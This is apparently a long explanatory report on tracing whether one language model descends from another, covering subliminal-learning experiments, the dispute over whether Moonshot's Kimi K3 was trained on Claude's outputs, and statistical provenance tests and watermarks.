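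Hadley and Gultepe dispute part of Blank's account. When they created teachers by adding a steering vector, the students' activations shifted along that vector. When they created teachers with instructions instead, the students adopted the preference at least as strongly, but without that shift. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because their vectors came from prompts such as a request to talk about cats, whereas Blank's came from the teacher's own instruction. An instruction to love cats could move the activations in a different direction from a request to talk about them. But Hadley and Gultepe also failed to train a steering vector directly on the lists from instructed teachers, which is harder to reconcile with Blank's account.

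Both teams agree that the signal depends on arbitrary details of the weights. Hadley and Gultepe tested this by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. If the lists carried meaningful associations, the noise should have weakened the effect, but it became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama.

### Pairs without a common base

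If the signal depends on chance details of the weights, it should transfer poorly between models built on different base models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tests this most thoroughly. It uses Pythia and OLMo, small open models that exist in versions differing only in their starting weights, the order of their training data or the data itself. Each student trained on lists of numbers generated by a teacher with a favourite animal.

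The team tried many training settings and counted how many students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did. The last column of the table gives the median gain for those students only, so the typical gain across all students was smaller.

| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: everything | 97% | 35.3 |
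| Pythia: starting weights, not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order, not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: everything | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: starting weights, not data | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: data, not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |
| Neither size nor starting weights (two Pythia models) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Not even architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

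The effect exceeded chance in every row, so a common base isn't strictly necessary, but it makes the effect much larger. Sharing only the starting weights preserved a modest part of the effect in Pythia and very little in OLMo, which suggests that the effect's size depends on the finished base model, not just on where its training began.

Some of the signal in these small models was simply how often the teacher used each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in a list with random draws that matched only those frequencies, and the new lists kept 40–92% of the effect in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo. Earlier studies of larger chat models had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so the Pythia results may not carry over to commercial models.

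When a trait fails to transfer, the cause can be the teacher or the student. In a comparison of versions of a model saved at different points in pretraining, some were good teachers but poor students. Swapping the roles of two models could also change the result considerably.

The advantage of a common base almost disappeared with a different kind of distillation, in which the student wrote ordinary text and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the 30, the teacher had more influence than one built on the student's own base. But this method can pass on the teacher's probability for the word "bear" directly, even when the word never appears in the text. In a related experiment, the effect shrank sharply when the team left animal names out of the training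 signal. A company that distils a rival's closed chatbot usually gets only text, not the full set of probabilities, so training on number lists is probably the closer comparison.

### Traits that ordinary text can carry

A teacher's preferences seem to pass between model families much more easily through ordinary language than through numbers. *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a 2025 post, reports that text from a Gemma model, filtered to remove any sign of the teacher's preference, passed that preference to Qwen and OLMo models about as readily as to Gemma itself. The post also reports that control data had no such effect.

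Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, found something similar without a teacher writing anything. They used a model to select examples that very slightly favoured some behaviour from an existing collection of better and worse answers to prompts. Students trained on the selection adopted the behaviour even when they came from a different model family. In one case, a student began answering in Spanish although the collection contained no Spanish.

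Their explanation is that a model's log-probabilities have a simple approximate structure. For a response $r$ to prompt $p$ under system prompt $s$,

$$\log P(r \mid s, p) \approx \langle \psi(p,r),\ \varphi(s)\rangle,$$

where $\psi$ turns the prompt and response into one list of numbers and $\varphi$ turns the system prompt into another. Almost any response therefore has some small positive or negative association with a behaviour such as speaking Spanish. One example has hardly any influence, but thousands that lean the same way add up. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) draws the same contrast with the number experiments, noting that these effects transfer to different student models whereas those of classical subliminal learning do not.

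The difference probably lies in where the associations come from. Models trained on similar text learn many of the same associations between words, so a slight bias in word choice can shift them all in the same direction. An association between owls and 412 exists only inside one model. Some readers of the 2025 post therefore argued that traits carried by ordinary text shouldn't count as subliminal learning. The distinction matters for tracing a model's history because only an association unique to one set of weights can be traced to them.

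### What each kind of inheritance says about lineage

Tang's figures give a rough idea of how strong such evidence can be. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, about 48% of students beat every control and gained at least 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and data order both differed, fewer than 1% beat every control and gained at least 9.4 points. A gain of 35 points is therefore at least 50 times as likely with a common base as without one. In OLMo, a gain of 9.6 points is more than 20 times as likely. These ratios come from small models and many different training settings, and they assume we know the student trained on the teacher's lists. Still, they are far higher than any ratio a shared jailbreak is likely to provide.

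No similar ratio exists for shared weaknesses, because Elmecker-Plakolm's team had no pools with separate teachers to compare. Even if distillation makes models fall to the same attacks, strong attacks and weak refusals have that effect on unrelated models too. SAR also describes a whole pool, so a low value doesn't show which models are related.

An investigator would find it harder to use a hidden trait than these experiments suggest. The researchers chose the trait, knew the teacher and had control students. An outsider would have to discover a shared preference and then find out how many unrelated models also have it. They might also look for the wrong trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) reports that in 75.3% of cases, the log-probability of some other trait increased more in the student than that of the teacher's own trait, even though students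 and teachers shared a base model. For example, a teacher that loved emerald could raise its student's preference for green more than for emerald. Because a preference for green is much more common, it would be weaker evidence of a shared teacher.

A trait that two models share could also come from a distant ancestor rather than a direct teacher. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three chains of ten students, each a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B that learned from the previous student's numbers. Across the three chains, the share of answers mentioning owls fell from 55.6% in the first student to 21.1% in the tenth, while the original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. These rates may be higher than usual because two of the chains started from teachers chosen because most of their output passed the filter.

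When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, the tenth students never mentioned owls in 180 answers. But a probe still detected a shift towards the original teachers on every prompt, and adding a tenth student's shift to the untrained model made it mention owls. The probe required the activations of the base model, the student and the teachers, which outsiders can rarely access for commercial systems. This is one reason to use formal tests of descent instead of searching for a single trait.

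The most serious limit is that inherited traits are weak evidence about the kind of copying companies usually argue over, in which a developer builds its own base model and then trains it on a rival's answers. Because the two models don't share a base, few of the rival's hidden traits would pass through data such as number lists, so their absence would do little to clear the developer. Traits carried by ordinary text are more likely to pass, but they can also reach a model through chatbot answers posted on the public web. A strong trait that passes only between models with a common base is good evidence of that base, but developers often get a base openly, by downloading the weights of a model such as Llama or Qwen.

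## The dispute over whether Kimi K3 was trained on Claude's outputs

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. US officials, Anthropic and OpenAI have accused Moonshot of training on the outputs of American models. They don't allege that it copied weights, and inherited traits reveal little when a model was trained only on another model's outputs. The dispute has therefore mostly been about account records, dates and the name K3 gives when asked what it is.

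### The accusations and the replies

Anthropic made its first accusation on February 23, almost five months before K3 came out. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

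Moonshot unveiled K3 on July 16 and said it performed "competitively" with Claude Fable 5 (Gordon 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*). Fable 5 was then the most capable model Anthropic sold to the general public. On July 22, the White House science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged that Moonshot had targeted Fable 5 through large-scale distillation. He presented no evidence that Moonshot had trained K3 on Fable's outputs (Chow 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

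*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several AI researchers called the accusation "political" or "reckless" and pointed out that a model's output has no copyright. It also quotes Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who wrote sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable went public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15. China rejected the claims and said its AI sector had progressed independently (*Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, The News International, 2026).

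In a more detailed account published on September 10, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic accused Moonshot of secretly passing some customers' requests to Claude and presenting Claude's answers as Kimi's. Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period. Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges and processed them to train its models. It attributes over 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot. On September 30, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

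### What account records can show

Account records are the most direct evidence in the dispute because they don't depend on comparing two models. Models can behave alike because they trained on the same web pages or converged independently, but neither would explain thousands of accounts. Anthropic says it identified the companies through IP addresses, request metadata and other technical indicators. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.

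Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic has published counts and descriptions but not the underlying logs. Anthropic also competes with Moonshot and supports the export controls that, in its view, these campaigns undermine. OpenAI's accusation makes Anthropic's more credible, although OpenAI also competes with Moonshot.

Even complete logs would show only that Moonshot collected Claude's answers, not that it trained on them. A company could also collect a rival's answers to compare products or, as Anthropic alleges here, to serve its own customers. The 23 million exchanges presumably include relayed customer requests, and Anthropic doesn't claim that Moonshot saved all of those, so the figure is not a count of training examples.

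The September account partly closes this gap by describing a system at Moonshot for turning saved exchanges into training data. However, it doesn't say which Kimi model was trained on that data, whereas Anthropic names Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 as Alibaba models distilled from Claude. Some of the exchanges from May to July may also have come too late to be used for K3. The 3.4 million exchanges in the February report came early enough, since Moonshot would have had them for months.

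A developer can also obtain Claude's answers without querying Claude. Anthropic says that another Chinese company, SenseTime, bought transcripts from vendors that had got them from services that logged their users' conversations. Account records that show no suspicious activity would therefore not prove that a developer had never trained on Claude's outputs.

### Fifteen days or five weeks

Xian counts the 15 days from July 1, presumably when Fable 5 became available again after the US government temporarily placed export controls on it. Anthropic's launch announcement for the model is dated June 9, about five weeks before K3's release.

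Either period is far too short to pretrain a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and K3's training data reportedly end in early 2026. Fine-tuning on another model's answers is much quicker, and a developer can start collecting them almost as soon as that model is released. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. So the dates rule out Fable as a source for K3's pretraining, but not for the last stages of its post-training.

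Anthropic's September account provides a better objection to Kratsios's claim. It describes the campaigns as aimed at Opus, a less capable line of Claude models, and says that Moonshot sent the vast majority of the relayed requests to Opus. Only one distillation case involved Fable, and the only attempt described was by Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. The most detailed public evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that Moonshot distilled Fable. But Opus models had been available for much longer than Fable, so Xian's reply doesn't answer the broader accusation.

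### When a model calls itself Claude

The most widely quoted evidence from K3 itself comes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He collected 48 answers to questions about its identity, and in 7 of them, or about 15%, K3 called itself Claude. The Qwen and GPT models he used for comparison gave 48 answers each and never called themselves Claude. If the answers were independent, a difference this large between K3 and one comparison model would arise by chance about 1% of the time.

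*Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* (2026), which summarises Greenblatt's study and adds its own tests, reports that most of K3's Claude answers came from a single phrasing of the question. The answers were therefore not independent. On July 17, K3 called itself Claude in 4 of 10 runs. On July 20, it called itself Kimi all ten times, and none of the 40 answers in the repeated tests named Claude. The researchers suspect a change on Moonshot's servers. If a developer can stop a model from calling itself Claude within three days, the absence of such answers from another model is very weak evidence about how that model was trained.

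Models also commonly misidentify themselves. *Some models don't identify with their official name* reports that 38 of 102 models gave another model's name at least once. Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, did so 39% of the time. In another survey, *Who do LLMs self-identify as*, about 8% of answers to short questions contained the wrong name. Most of the models that gave a wrong name identified as ChatGPT or Claude, and Kimi models mostly identified as Claude.

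Anthropic's models also misidentify themselves in Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes answers that it is DeepSeek when asked what model it is, and in June 2026 there were reports that Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes called itself Qwen. Anyone who takes K3's answers as proof that Moonshot distilled Claude would also have to conclude that Anthropic distilled Chinese models.

**AI-written web text** could explain both. The web contains many chatbot answers, some of which include the chatbot's name, and a model trained on these pages may repeat the name as its own. Chinese pages probably contain far more answers from DeepSeek and Qwen than from Claude, which Anthropic doesn't sell in China. That accounts well for Claude's mistakes, which occur in Chinese.

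This explanation accounts less well for K3's mistakes in English, where one would expect K3 to claim to be ChatGPT. *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred* tested the base version of OLMo-3-32B, which called itself a GPT model in 25.6% of answers and Claude in 4.0%. One possible reply is that developers train their models specifically not to claim to be ChatGPT, an error for which DeepSeek V3 became well known, and take less care to prevent claims to be Claude. Greenblatt's study gives this some support, since K3's hidden reasoning mentioned OpenAI as a creator it should avoid claiming three times as often as Anthropic.

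Some people doubt that distillation is the cause because a company copying Claude could replace the name in the training data. The OLMo experiment shows that this might not be enough to stop a model from calling itself Claude. The researchers collected Claude Sonnet 4's answers to 1,000 everyday questions, dropped every example that named a model or a developer, and fine-tuned OLMo on the rest. It then called itself Claude 52.8% of the time, compared with 2.8% for a copy trained on human-written answers.

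They think OLMo had already learned from web text to associate Claude's writing style with its name, so training it to write that way brought out the name. Rewriting the answers in crude "caveman" English removed nearly all of the effect in two of the three other models tested. The experiment used only one training run per setting, but the gap between 52.8% and 2.8% is too large for that to matter much.

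This result supports both sides. Distillation could have produced K3's answers even if Moonshot had removed every mention of Claude. But a thousand ordinary answers in Claude's style were enough, and a developer could pick up far more from public pages without an account. The researchers consider a model's answer about its identity weak evidence of distillation. To assign it a likelihood ratio, someone would need to know how often models with similar web data but no Claude distillation make the same claim in English.

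Greenblatt's second finding seems more specific. When he wrote the beginning of K3's answer and let the model continue, it produced identifiers such as claude-opus-4-5-20251101, which software uses to request a particular version of Claude. According to the summary of his study, real Claude models never use these identifiers for themselves. That would suggest that K3 had learned from records of software calling Claude, not just from copied conversations.

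However, the labels also appear on public pages, including in text written by Claude. In a January 2026 forum post, *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity*, a user reports that Claude gave a dated label for itself in Anthropic's app, then the exact label above for Opus 4.5. A model trained on such pages could complete the label when given the start of the answer. The finding would be much stronger if unrelated models with equally recent training data failed to complete the label from the same opening.

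Routing is another possible cause, because the model that answers may not be the one the user asked for. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes resellers that send requests for an expensive model to a cheaper one, so a user who pays for Claude might be talking to Qwen. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot did the reverse and gave Claude to customers who asked for Kimi. If so, some "Kimi" answers that named Claude may have been correct, and they would be evidence that Moonshot relayed requests to Claude, not that it trained Kimi on Claude's outputs.

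Hidden instructions can also change the name a model gives itself. The survey of 102 models left out 25 others because every available provider added its own instructions. Researchers could avoid both problems by running K3 on their own computers once Moonshot publishes the weights, which it promised to do by July 27. Later changes to Moonshot's servers would not affect those copies.

### Style and behaviour

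K3 doesn't write much like Claude. In the July tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 introduced 88% of its honest answers with phrases such as "I want to be direct with you", compared with 11% for K3 and none for GPT-5.2. Sonnet used no em-dashes in these answers, while GPT-5.2 used them in 92% of its answers and K3 in 95%. Telling K3 that it was Claude barely changed its style.

Like Claude, K3 rarely lied when the scenario rewarded lying (about 1% of the time), but GPT-5.2's rate was also close to zero. On personality questionnaires, K3 was statistically indistinguishable from Sonnet on seven of eight traits. GLM 5.2 matched Sonnet almost as well, so the similarity probably reflects what assistants in general have in common.

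The lack of a Claude-like voice is only weak evidence in Moonshot's favour. The researchers chose the phrases by hand and compared K3 with a Sonnet model, while Anthropic says Moonshot mainly used Opus. The campaigns also allegedly targeted reasoning, coding and tool use, and a student model could learn much from that material without picking up Claude's conversational habits.

Greenblatt found that K3 phrased its values as Claude does, but that its hidden reasoning was closer to that of OpenAI's models. This fits OpenAI's later accusation. But OpenAI has also released open models whose reasoning anyone can read, so the similarity could have arisen without covert collection.

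K3's weaknesses might be informative too. Some testers found it surprisingly weak at computer security, and one person suggested that Claude's safeguards had kept answers on that subject out of K3's training data. Zvi Mowshowitz, who relays the exchange in *On Kimi K3*, finds the idea interesting. But the person who suggested it had seen the same weakness in every open-weight model, and thought a general lag in reasoning was more likely the cause.

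### Did Claude's outputs make K3 good?

The dispute has confused whether Moonshot used any of Claude's outputs with whether those outputs account for K3's ability. Kratsios's talk of stolen technology suggests that if Moonshot used the outputs, they must account for K3's ability, which doesn't follow. Xian's joke rests on the opposite mistake, since Moonshot could have built most of K3 itself and still have used Claude's answers near the end of training.

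On the first question, the accusers have the better case. K3 probably did learn from some of Claude's outputs, and the evidence for this doesn't depend on what K3 calls itself. The accusers have account records that Anthropic traced to Moonshot's staff, a description of a system for turning saved exchanges into training data, and a similar complaint from a second company. Moonshot's defenders can fairly reply that no independent party has checked the records and that none of the published details mention K3. But if Anthropic's description is accurate, Moonshot was preparing this data for training in the months before its most important release, and it would have had little reason to leave all of it out.

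Moonshot's case is strongest on the second question. Mowshowitz thinks that distillation is "clearly part of the story" but nowhere near all of it. K3 was the largest open-weight model yet released, and size alone would explain many of its gains. Moonshot also says that changes to its architecture, data and training made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computing power into ability. On a preliminary estimate of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, K3 fell exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models, about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic, so there was no unexpected leap for distillation to explain. But if Chinese developers had been distilling American models for some time, the trend already includes the benefit.

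Greenblatt tried to judge K3's pretraining separately by testing it on math problems that a model has to solve without writing out its reasoning. Training on Claude's worked answers should affect this ability less than others. He placed K3 about halfway between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, or roughly eight months behind. Mowshowitz's best guess for K3 as a whole is six months behind. If both figures are right, post-training, including distillation, closed about two months of the gap. But they are rough estimates made in different ways, and the difference could easily be noise.

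The amount of data doesn't settle the question either. Suppose Moonshot had trained on all 26.4 million exchanges in Anthropic's two reports, and each contained 2,000 tokens (an invented figure). That would be about 53 billion tokens, or 0.4% of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. But post-training can change a model with far less data, as DeepSeek's R1 showed. Anthropic says its research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it gives no figures, so outsiders can't compare those gains with K3's.

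Directly measuring how much of K3's ability came from Claude would require post-training two copies of K3's base model, one with Claude's outputs and one without, and comparing their scores. Only Moonshot has the data to do this. Statistical tests of descent might help outsiders determine whether K3 was trained on Claude's outputs, but even a positive result would not show how much those outputs contributed to K3's ability.

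## Tests of whether one model descends from another

A test of descent needs a signal that persists in a model's descendants and rarely appears in unrelated models. Many jailbreaks carry over to descendants but also work on unrelated models. Investigators can find better signals by testing many candidates on models whose history they know and keeping the ones that distinguish descendants from unrelated models.

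Nils Lukas, Yuxuan Zhang and Florian Kerschbaum did this for image classifiers in 2021. They looked for "conferrable" adversarial examples, altered pictures that a source model and models derived from it put in the same wrong category, but that independently trained models don't. To find them, they trained surrogates, which they derived from the source model (for example, by training on its answers), and reference models, which they trained independently. If $T_S(x)$ is the share of surrogates that put picture $x$ in a chosen wrong category, and $T_R(x)$ is the share of reference models that do, then

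$$\text{conferrability} = T_S(x)\,\big(1 - T_R(x)\big).$$

A picture that fools 90% of the surrogates and 90% of the reference models scores 0.09, while one that fools 70% of the surrogates and 5% of the reference models scores about 0.67. The pictures Lukas and colleagues selected separated surrogates from independent models perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0, compared with 0.63 for earlier methods.

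Under-trained tokens are a natural source of such oddities in language models. Developers often build a tokenizer from one collection of text and train the model on another, so the vocabulary can include tokens that hardly ever occur in training. The best-known example is SolidGoldMagikarp, a Reddit username that some of OpenAI's older models could not repeat. In 2024 Sander Land and Max Bartolo published an automatic method for detecting these tokens, based mainly on the vectors a model stores for its vocabulary, and found them in a wide range of models.

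Models with the same tokenizer tend to fail on some of the same tokens. If a chatbot of unknown origin fails on tokens peculiar to one company's tokenizer, it probably uses that tokenizer. It may not have that company's weights, though, because several tokenizers are public and anyone can train a new model with them. How a model misreads a token may be more informative. Training barely changes the vector of a token that rarely appears in the training data, so separately trained models should misread the token differently, while a fine-tuned copy should often make the same mistake as the original.

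In *UTF*, also from 2024, Jiacheng Cai and colleagues instead trained a model to give a fixed reply to certain strings of under-trained tokens, so that its owner could recognise copies. An unrelated model would almost never give that reply. Unlike natural marks, a planted mark like this works only if the owner adds it before anyone copies the model.

Some tests detect copied weights, as in a fine-tuned version of an open model, while others detect copied outputs, as in distillation. A test that works for one may fail for the other, because experiments on subliminal learning showed that hidden traits often don't pass to a student model with a different base model.

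### The order of the training data

Developers usually shuffle their training data. The resulting order is random, and training an unrelated model can't reproduce its effects except by chance. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, turned this into a test. Language models predict text from late in their training slightly better than text from earlier on, and some of this difference survives fine-tuning. The owner of the source model takes passages $x_i$ from its training data and measures how probable the suspect model finds each one. The test statistic is

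$$\phi = \rho\left(\log\frac{P_{\text{suspect}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{ref}}(x_i)},\ t_i\right),$$

where $t_i$ is the passage's position in training and $\rho$ is the rank correlation. Dividing by the probability from an independent reference model corrects for the fact that some passages are easier to predict than others, much as Jo and colleagues corrected for question difficulty.

The correlations were usually tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1. But with a million passages, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.001, so a correlation of 0.006 would arise by chance only about once in a billion tests.

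"Unrelated" means independent of the random shuffle. A model trained on the same text in a different order counts as unrelated, so shared data can't cause a false positive. The investigator also doesn't need to choose a representative set of unrelated models, because the p-value is exact as long as the owner shuffled the data randomly.

The team tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, and the p-value was at most $10^{-8}$ for all but six. The three weakest results came from small models that had become much worse than their base models at predicting the original training text. Six base models trained on neither of the two Pythia data orders all had p-values above 0.1. The test also showed that a Pythia model researchers often use had apparently been mislabelled as trained on the dataset without duplicates, when it had been trained on the full dataset ($p = 10^{-60}$).

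The main obstacle is that the test requires the source model's training data in the order it was trained on, which few companies publish. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles, so that others could check a result. The test also requires the probability that the suspect model assigns to each passage. If the suspect returns only text, the investigator can estimate these probabilities from how often it continues a passage with the right token. For one OLMo model, sampling a single continuation for each of three million passages gave a p-value of 0.00016.

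A small p-value shows only that the suspect model depends in some way on the source model's training run. In all these experiments, that dependence came from copied weights. A model trained on the source's answers would also depend on that run, but the team did not test whether the dependence would be strong enough to detect.

### Shared mistakes and badly chosen comparisons

Wrong answers can also help identify the weights a model started from. The test in *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) requires next-token probabilities from the source model but only text from the suspect. It uses 40 multiple-choice questions, selected for each source from a pool of 3,000. The source must get each question wrong, usually pick the same wrong option however the options are ordered, and on average prefer it to the alternatives. An unrelated model, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, must usually pick a different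 option, which helps to exclude wrong answers that models in general tend to give. The suspect's score is the share of its answers that repeat the source's mistakes.

Selecting the questions makes a large difference. On 40 random questions, Qwen2.5-7B chose the same option as its instruction-tuned version 32 times and as a separate Qwen3 model 21 times. On the 40 selected questions, it matched the instruction-tuned version 39 times and the Qwen3 model 10 times.

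The full evaluation covered 56 models in seven groups, each descended from a different base model. Of the 770 pairs, 98 were related, meaning both models came from the same group. Stemma had an AUROC of 0.967 and detected 87.8% of related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1%. It did slightly better when the suspects had different system prompts or sampling settings.

The evaluation includes six distilled models, but Zhang and colleagues group each one with the base model whose weights it inherited, not with its teacher. For example, they treat a Mistral model that learned from a DeepSeek model's outputs as a relative of Mistral. The results are therefore about copied weights and don't show whether Stemma could identify a student's teacher when the two have different base models.

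Ivica Nikolić and colleagues developed an older method that counts how often a suspect model's next token matches the source's, then compares that rate with the rates for a set of unrelated models. If those unrelated models are poorly chosen, the method can produce a false accusation. Kuditipudi and colleagues applied it to two Pythia models that had separate training runs on nearly the same text. The second Pythia model matched the first 79.8% of the time, while ten models from other developers matched the first 49–65% of the time. That put the second model more than four standard deviations above the comparison group's average, so the method wrongly identified it as a descendant of the first. An actual fine-tuned descendant matched less often, at 77.1%.

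The ten comparison models differed from the source in data as well as weights, so the method wrongly treated the effect of shared data as evidence of descent. Including other models trained on similar text would have revealed the problem.

Stemma's evaluation includes some close comparisons, since three of its seven groups are Qwen models. But its 1% false-positive rate is an average over 672 unrelated pairs, which allows about seven errors, and only 96 of those pairs compare models from different Qwen groups. If all seven errors fell among those 96, the false-positive rate for such pairs would be about 7%. A rate measured on a varied collection of models can therefore be far too low for two models with similar training.

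### Copied outputs

Chen and Du (2026) test directly for distillation in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*. They trained 50 "shadow" models on a teacher's worked reasoning and another 50 on reference answers written without the teacher. In the main experiment, the teacher was Qwen2.5-7B, and all the shadow and suspect models started from Llama-3.2-3B, so the suspects shared no weights with the teacher. They then measured how well each model predicted the teacher's reasoning on 500 questions.

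If $g_i$ is a suspect's score on question $i$, the test compares how likely that score would be for a distilled model and for an independent one, then adds up the evidence:

$$\Lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{500}\log\frac{p(g_i \mid \text{distilled})}{p(g_i \mid \text{independent})}.$$

The shadow models supply both probabilities. They also account for each question's difficulty, because the test compares the suspect with other models on the same question.

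Single questions barely separated the two groups, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.67, but together they separated them perfectly. An AUROC of 0.67 corresponds to a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations between two bell-shaped distributions. Adding up the results of 500 independent questions would multiply that gap by $\sqrt{500}$, to about 14 standard deviations. Real questions are not fully independent, but a much smaller gap would still be enough to separate the groups.

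At a significance level of 0.02, the test flagged every distilled suspect and no independent one. With 50 independent shadows, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, so the study can't show whether the test would be reliable at stricter levels. The main experiment covered only one teacher and one base model for the students, although the two groups were even further apart when the students were Qwen models too. The investigator must be able to query the teacher, know how the suspect was trained, and have questions from the suspect's training data. The teacher's owner might get such questions from account logs, which would already be evidence of copying. One version of the score requires only the suspect's choice of next token, while the others require its next-token probabilities.

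The independent group is the weakest part of the design. Its models learned from reference answers, not from another model's reasoning. A student of a different teacher might also predict Qwen's reasoning better than they do, just because it learned a similar step-by-step style. In commercial disputes, a model that didn't learn from the rival in question has often learned from another rival or from chatbot text on the web. The test would need a third group of shadow models, trained on a different teacher's reasoning, to distinguish these possibilities.

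### Habits in using tools

*When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included a control of this kind when it compared how AI agents use tools in simulated customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight. It separated the tools that every successful model used from those that some successful models skipped, because agreement on a necessary step is weak evidence of common training. In one task, for example, Claude and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both looked up the customer by email first, but GPT-5 completed the task without doing so, which showed that the lookup was optional. The overall similarity score combines these optional choices with the order in which a model uses tools, such as checking a record after changing it, and how it reuses the results.

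In a controlled test, the team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 200 records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing such tasks. The control was DeepSeek-R1, whose records were not used in the fine-tuning. The table compares the new score with a standard one that measures how many edits would turn one model's sequence of tool calls into the other's.

| Similarity to | Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
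| Claude (teacher) | Tool-use habits | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (control) | Tool-use habits | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Claude (teacher) | Edits needed | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (control) | Edits needed | 0.39 | 0.59 |

By the standard measure, the student became much more like both models, probably because it had become better at the tasks. Without the control, someone could easily have mistaken that improvement for inheritance from Claude. The student's habits became more like those of the teacher only, which is much better evidence of copying. But the study covered a single student, which learned from the same benchmark that supplied most of the test tasks.

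The comparison of model families is less convincing because it rests on only three pairs. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.2%, and two DeepSeek models scored 86.7%, about six points higher than the 81.1% for DeepSeek-R1 and Sonnet.

Among models from outside Anthropic, Kimi K2's reasoning version was the most similar to Sonnet. It scored 82.7%, while Opus scored 83.0% on the same tasks. Yang and colleagues suggest that Kimi may have inherited Claude's habits. However, GLM-4.6 scored 80.3%, and DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 78.6% on the full set of tasks to 81.1% on the sample used for the family comparison. The choice of tasks can therefore change a score by about as much as the gap between Kimi and GLM. The test needs only a record of what the suspected model does, but the study gives no false-positive rate, so these percentages can't support a formal conclusion about Kimi.

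### Marks planted in advance

An owner can avoid some of these problems by planting a mark. In Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, the owner trains a model before release to build its conclusions from a private set of sentence structures whenever it answers questions on one subject, such as medical diagnosis. To test a suspect, the owner asks 100 ordinary questions on that subject and counts how many conclusions use these structures. The team assumed that an unmarked model would produce them by chance in at most 2.95% of answers. To keep the false-positive rate below 1 in 1,000, they set the threshold at

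$$100 \times 0.0295 + \sqrt{\frac{100}{2}\ln 1000} \approx 21.5,$$

rounded up to 22. The test requires only text from the suspect. It detected the mark in all 57 combinations of marked model and operating conditions, and in none of the unmarked models the team tested. Sun and colleagues report that the mark also passed to students trained on a marked model's answers, so it can reveal copied outputs as well as copied weights.

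A watermark is a pattern in the text a model produces, and adding one doesn't require changing the model's weights. For each possible next token, a secret key and the preceding few tokens determine a pseudorandom number, and the model tends to choose tokens with high numbers. In many schemes, each token keeps its normal probability when averaged over all possible keys, so readers don't notice the watermark. A student model trained on enough of this text acquires a faint preference for the same tokens.

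*Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic watermarks text from Claude models released since August 2026. The watermarks came too late to help with the dispute over Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July.

The preference is hard to find by counting tokens in the student's answers, so Chang and colleagues look for it indirectly. They run the suspect's answers through a small, fixed model and calculate the gradient, the change to that model's weights that would make the answers more likely. They do the same for answers the teacher wrote using its real key and using each of 999 decoy keys. Next, they remove the directions along which the gradients of 43 unmarked models mainly vary, since these reflect things like subject and format. What remains of the suspect's gradient should be closest to the gradient for the real key. If $S(k)$ is the cosine similarity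 for key $k$, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of decoys with } S(\text{decoy}) \ge S(\text{real key})}{1000}.$$

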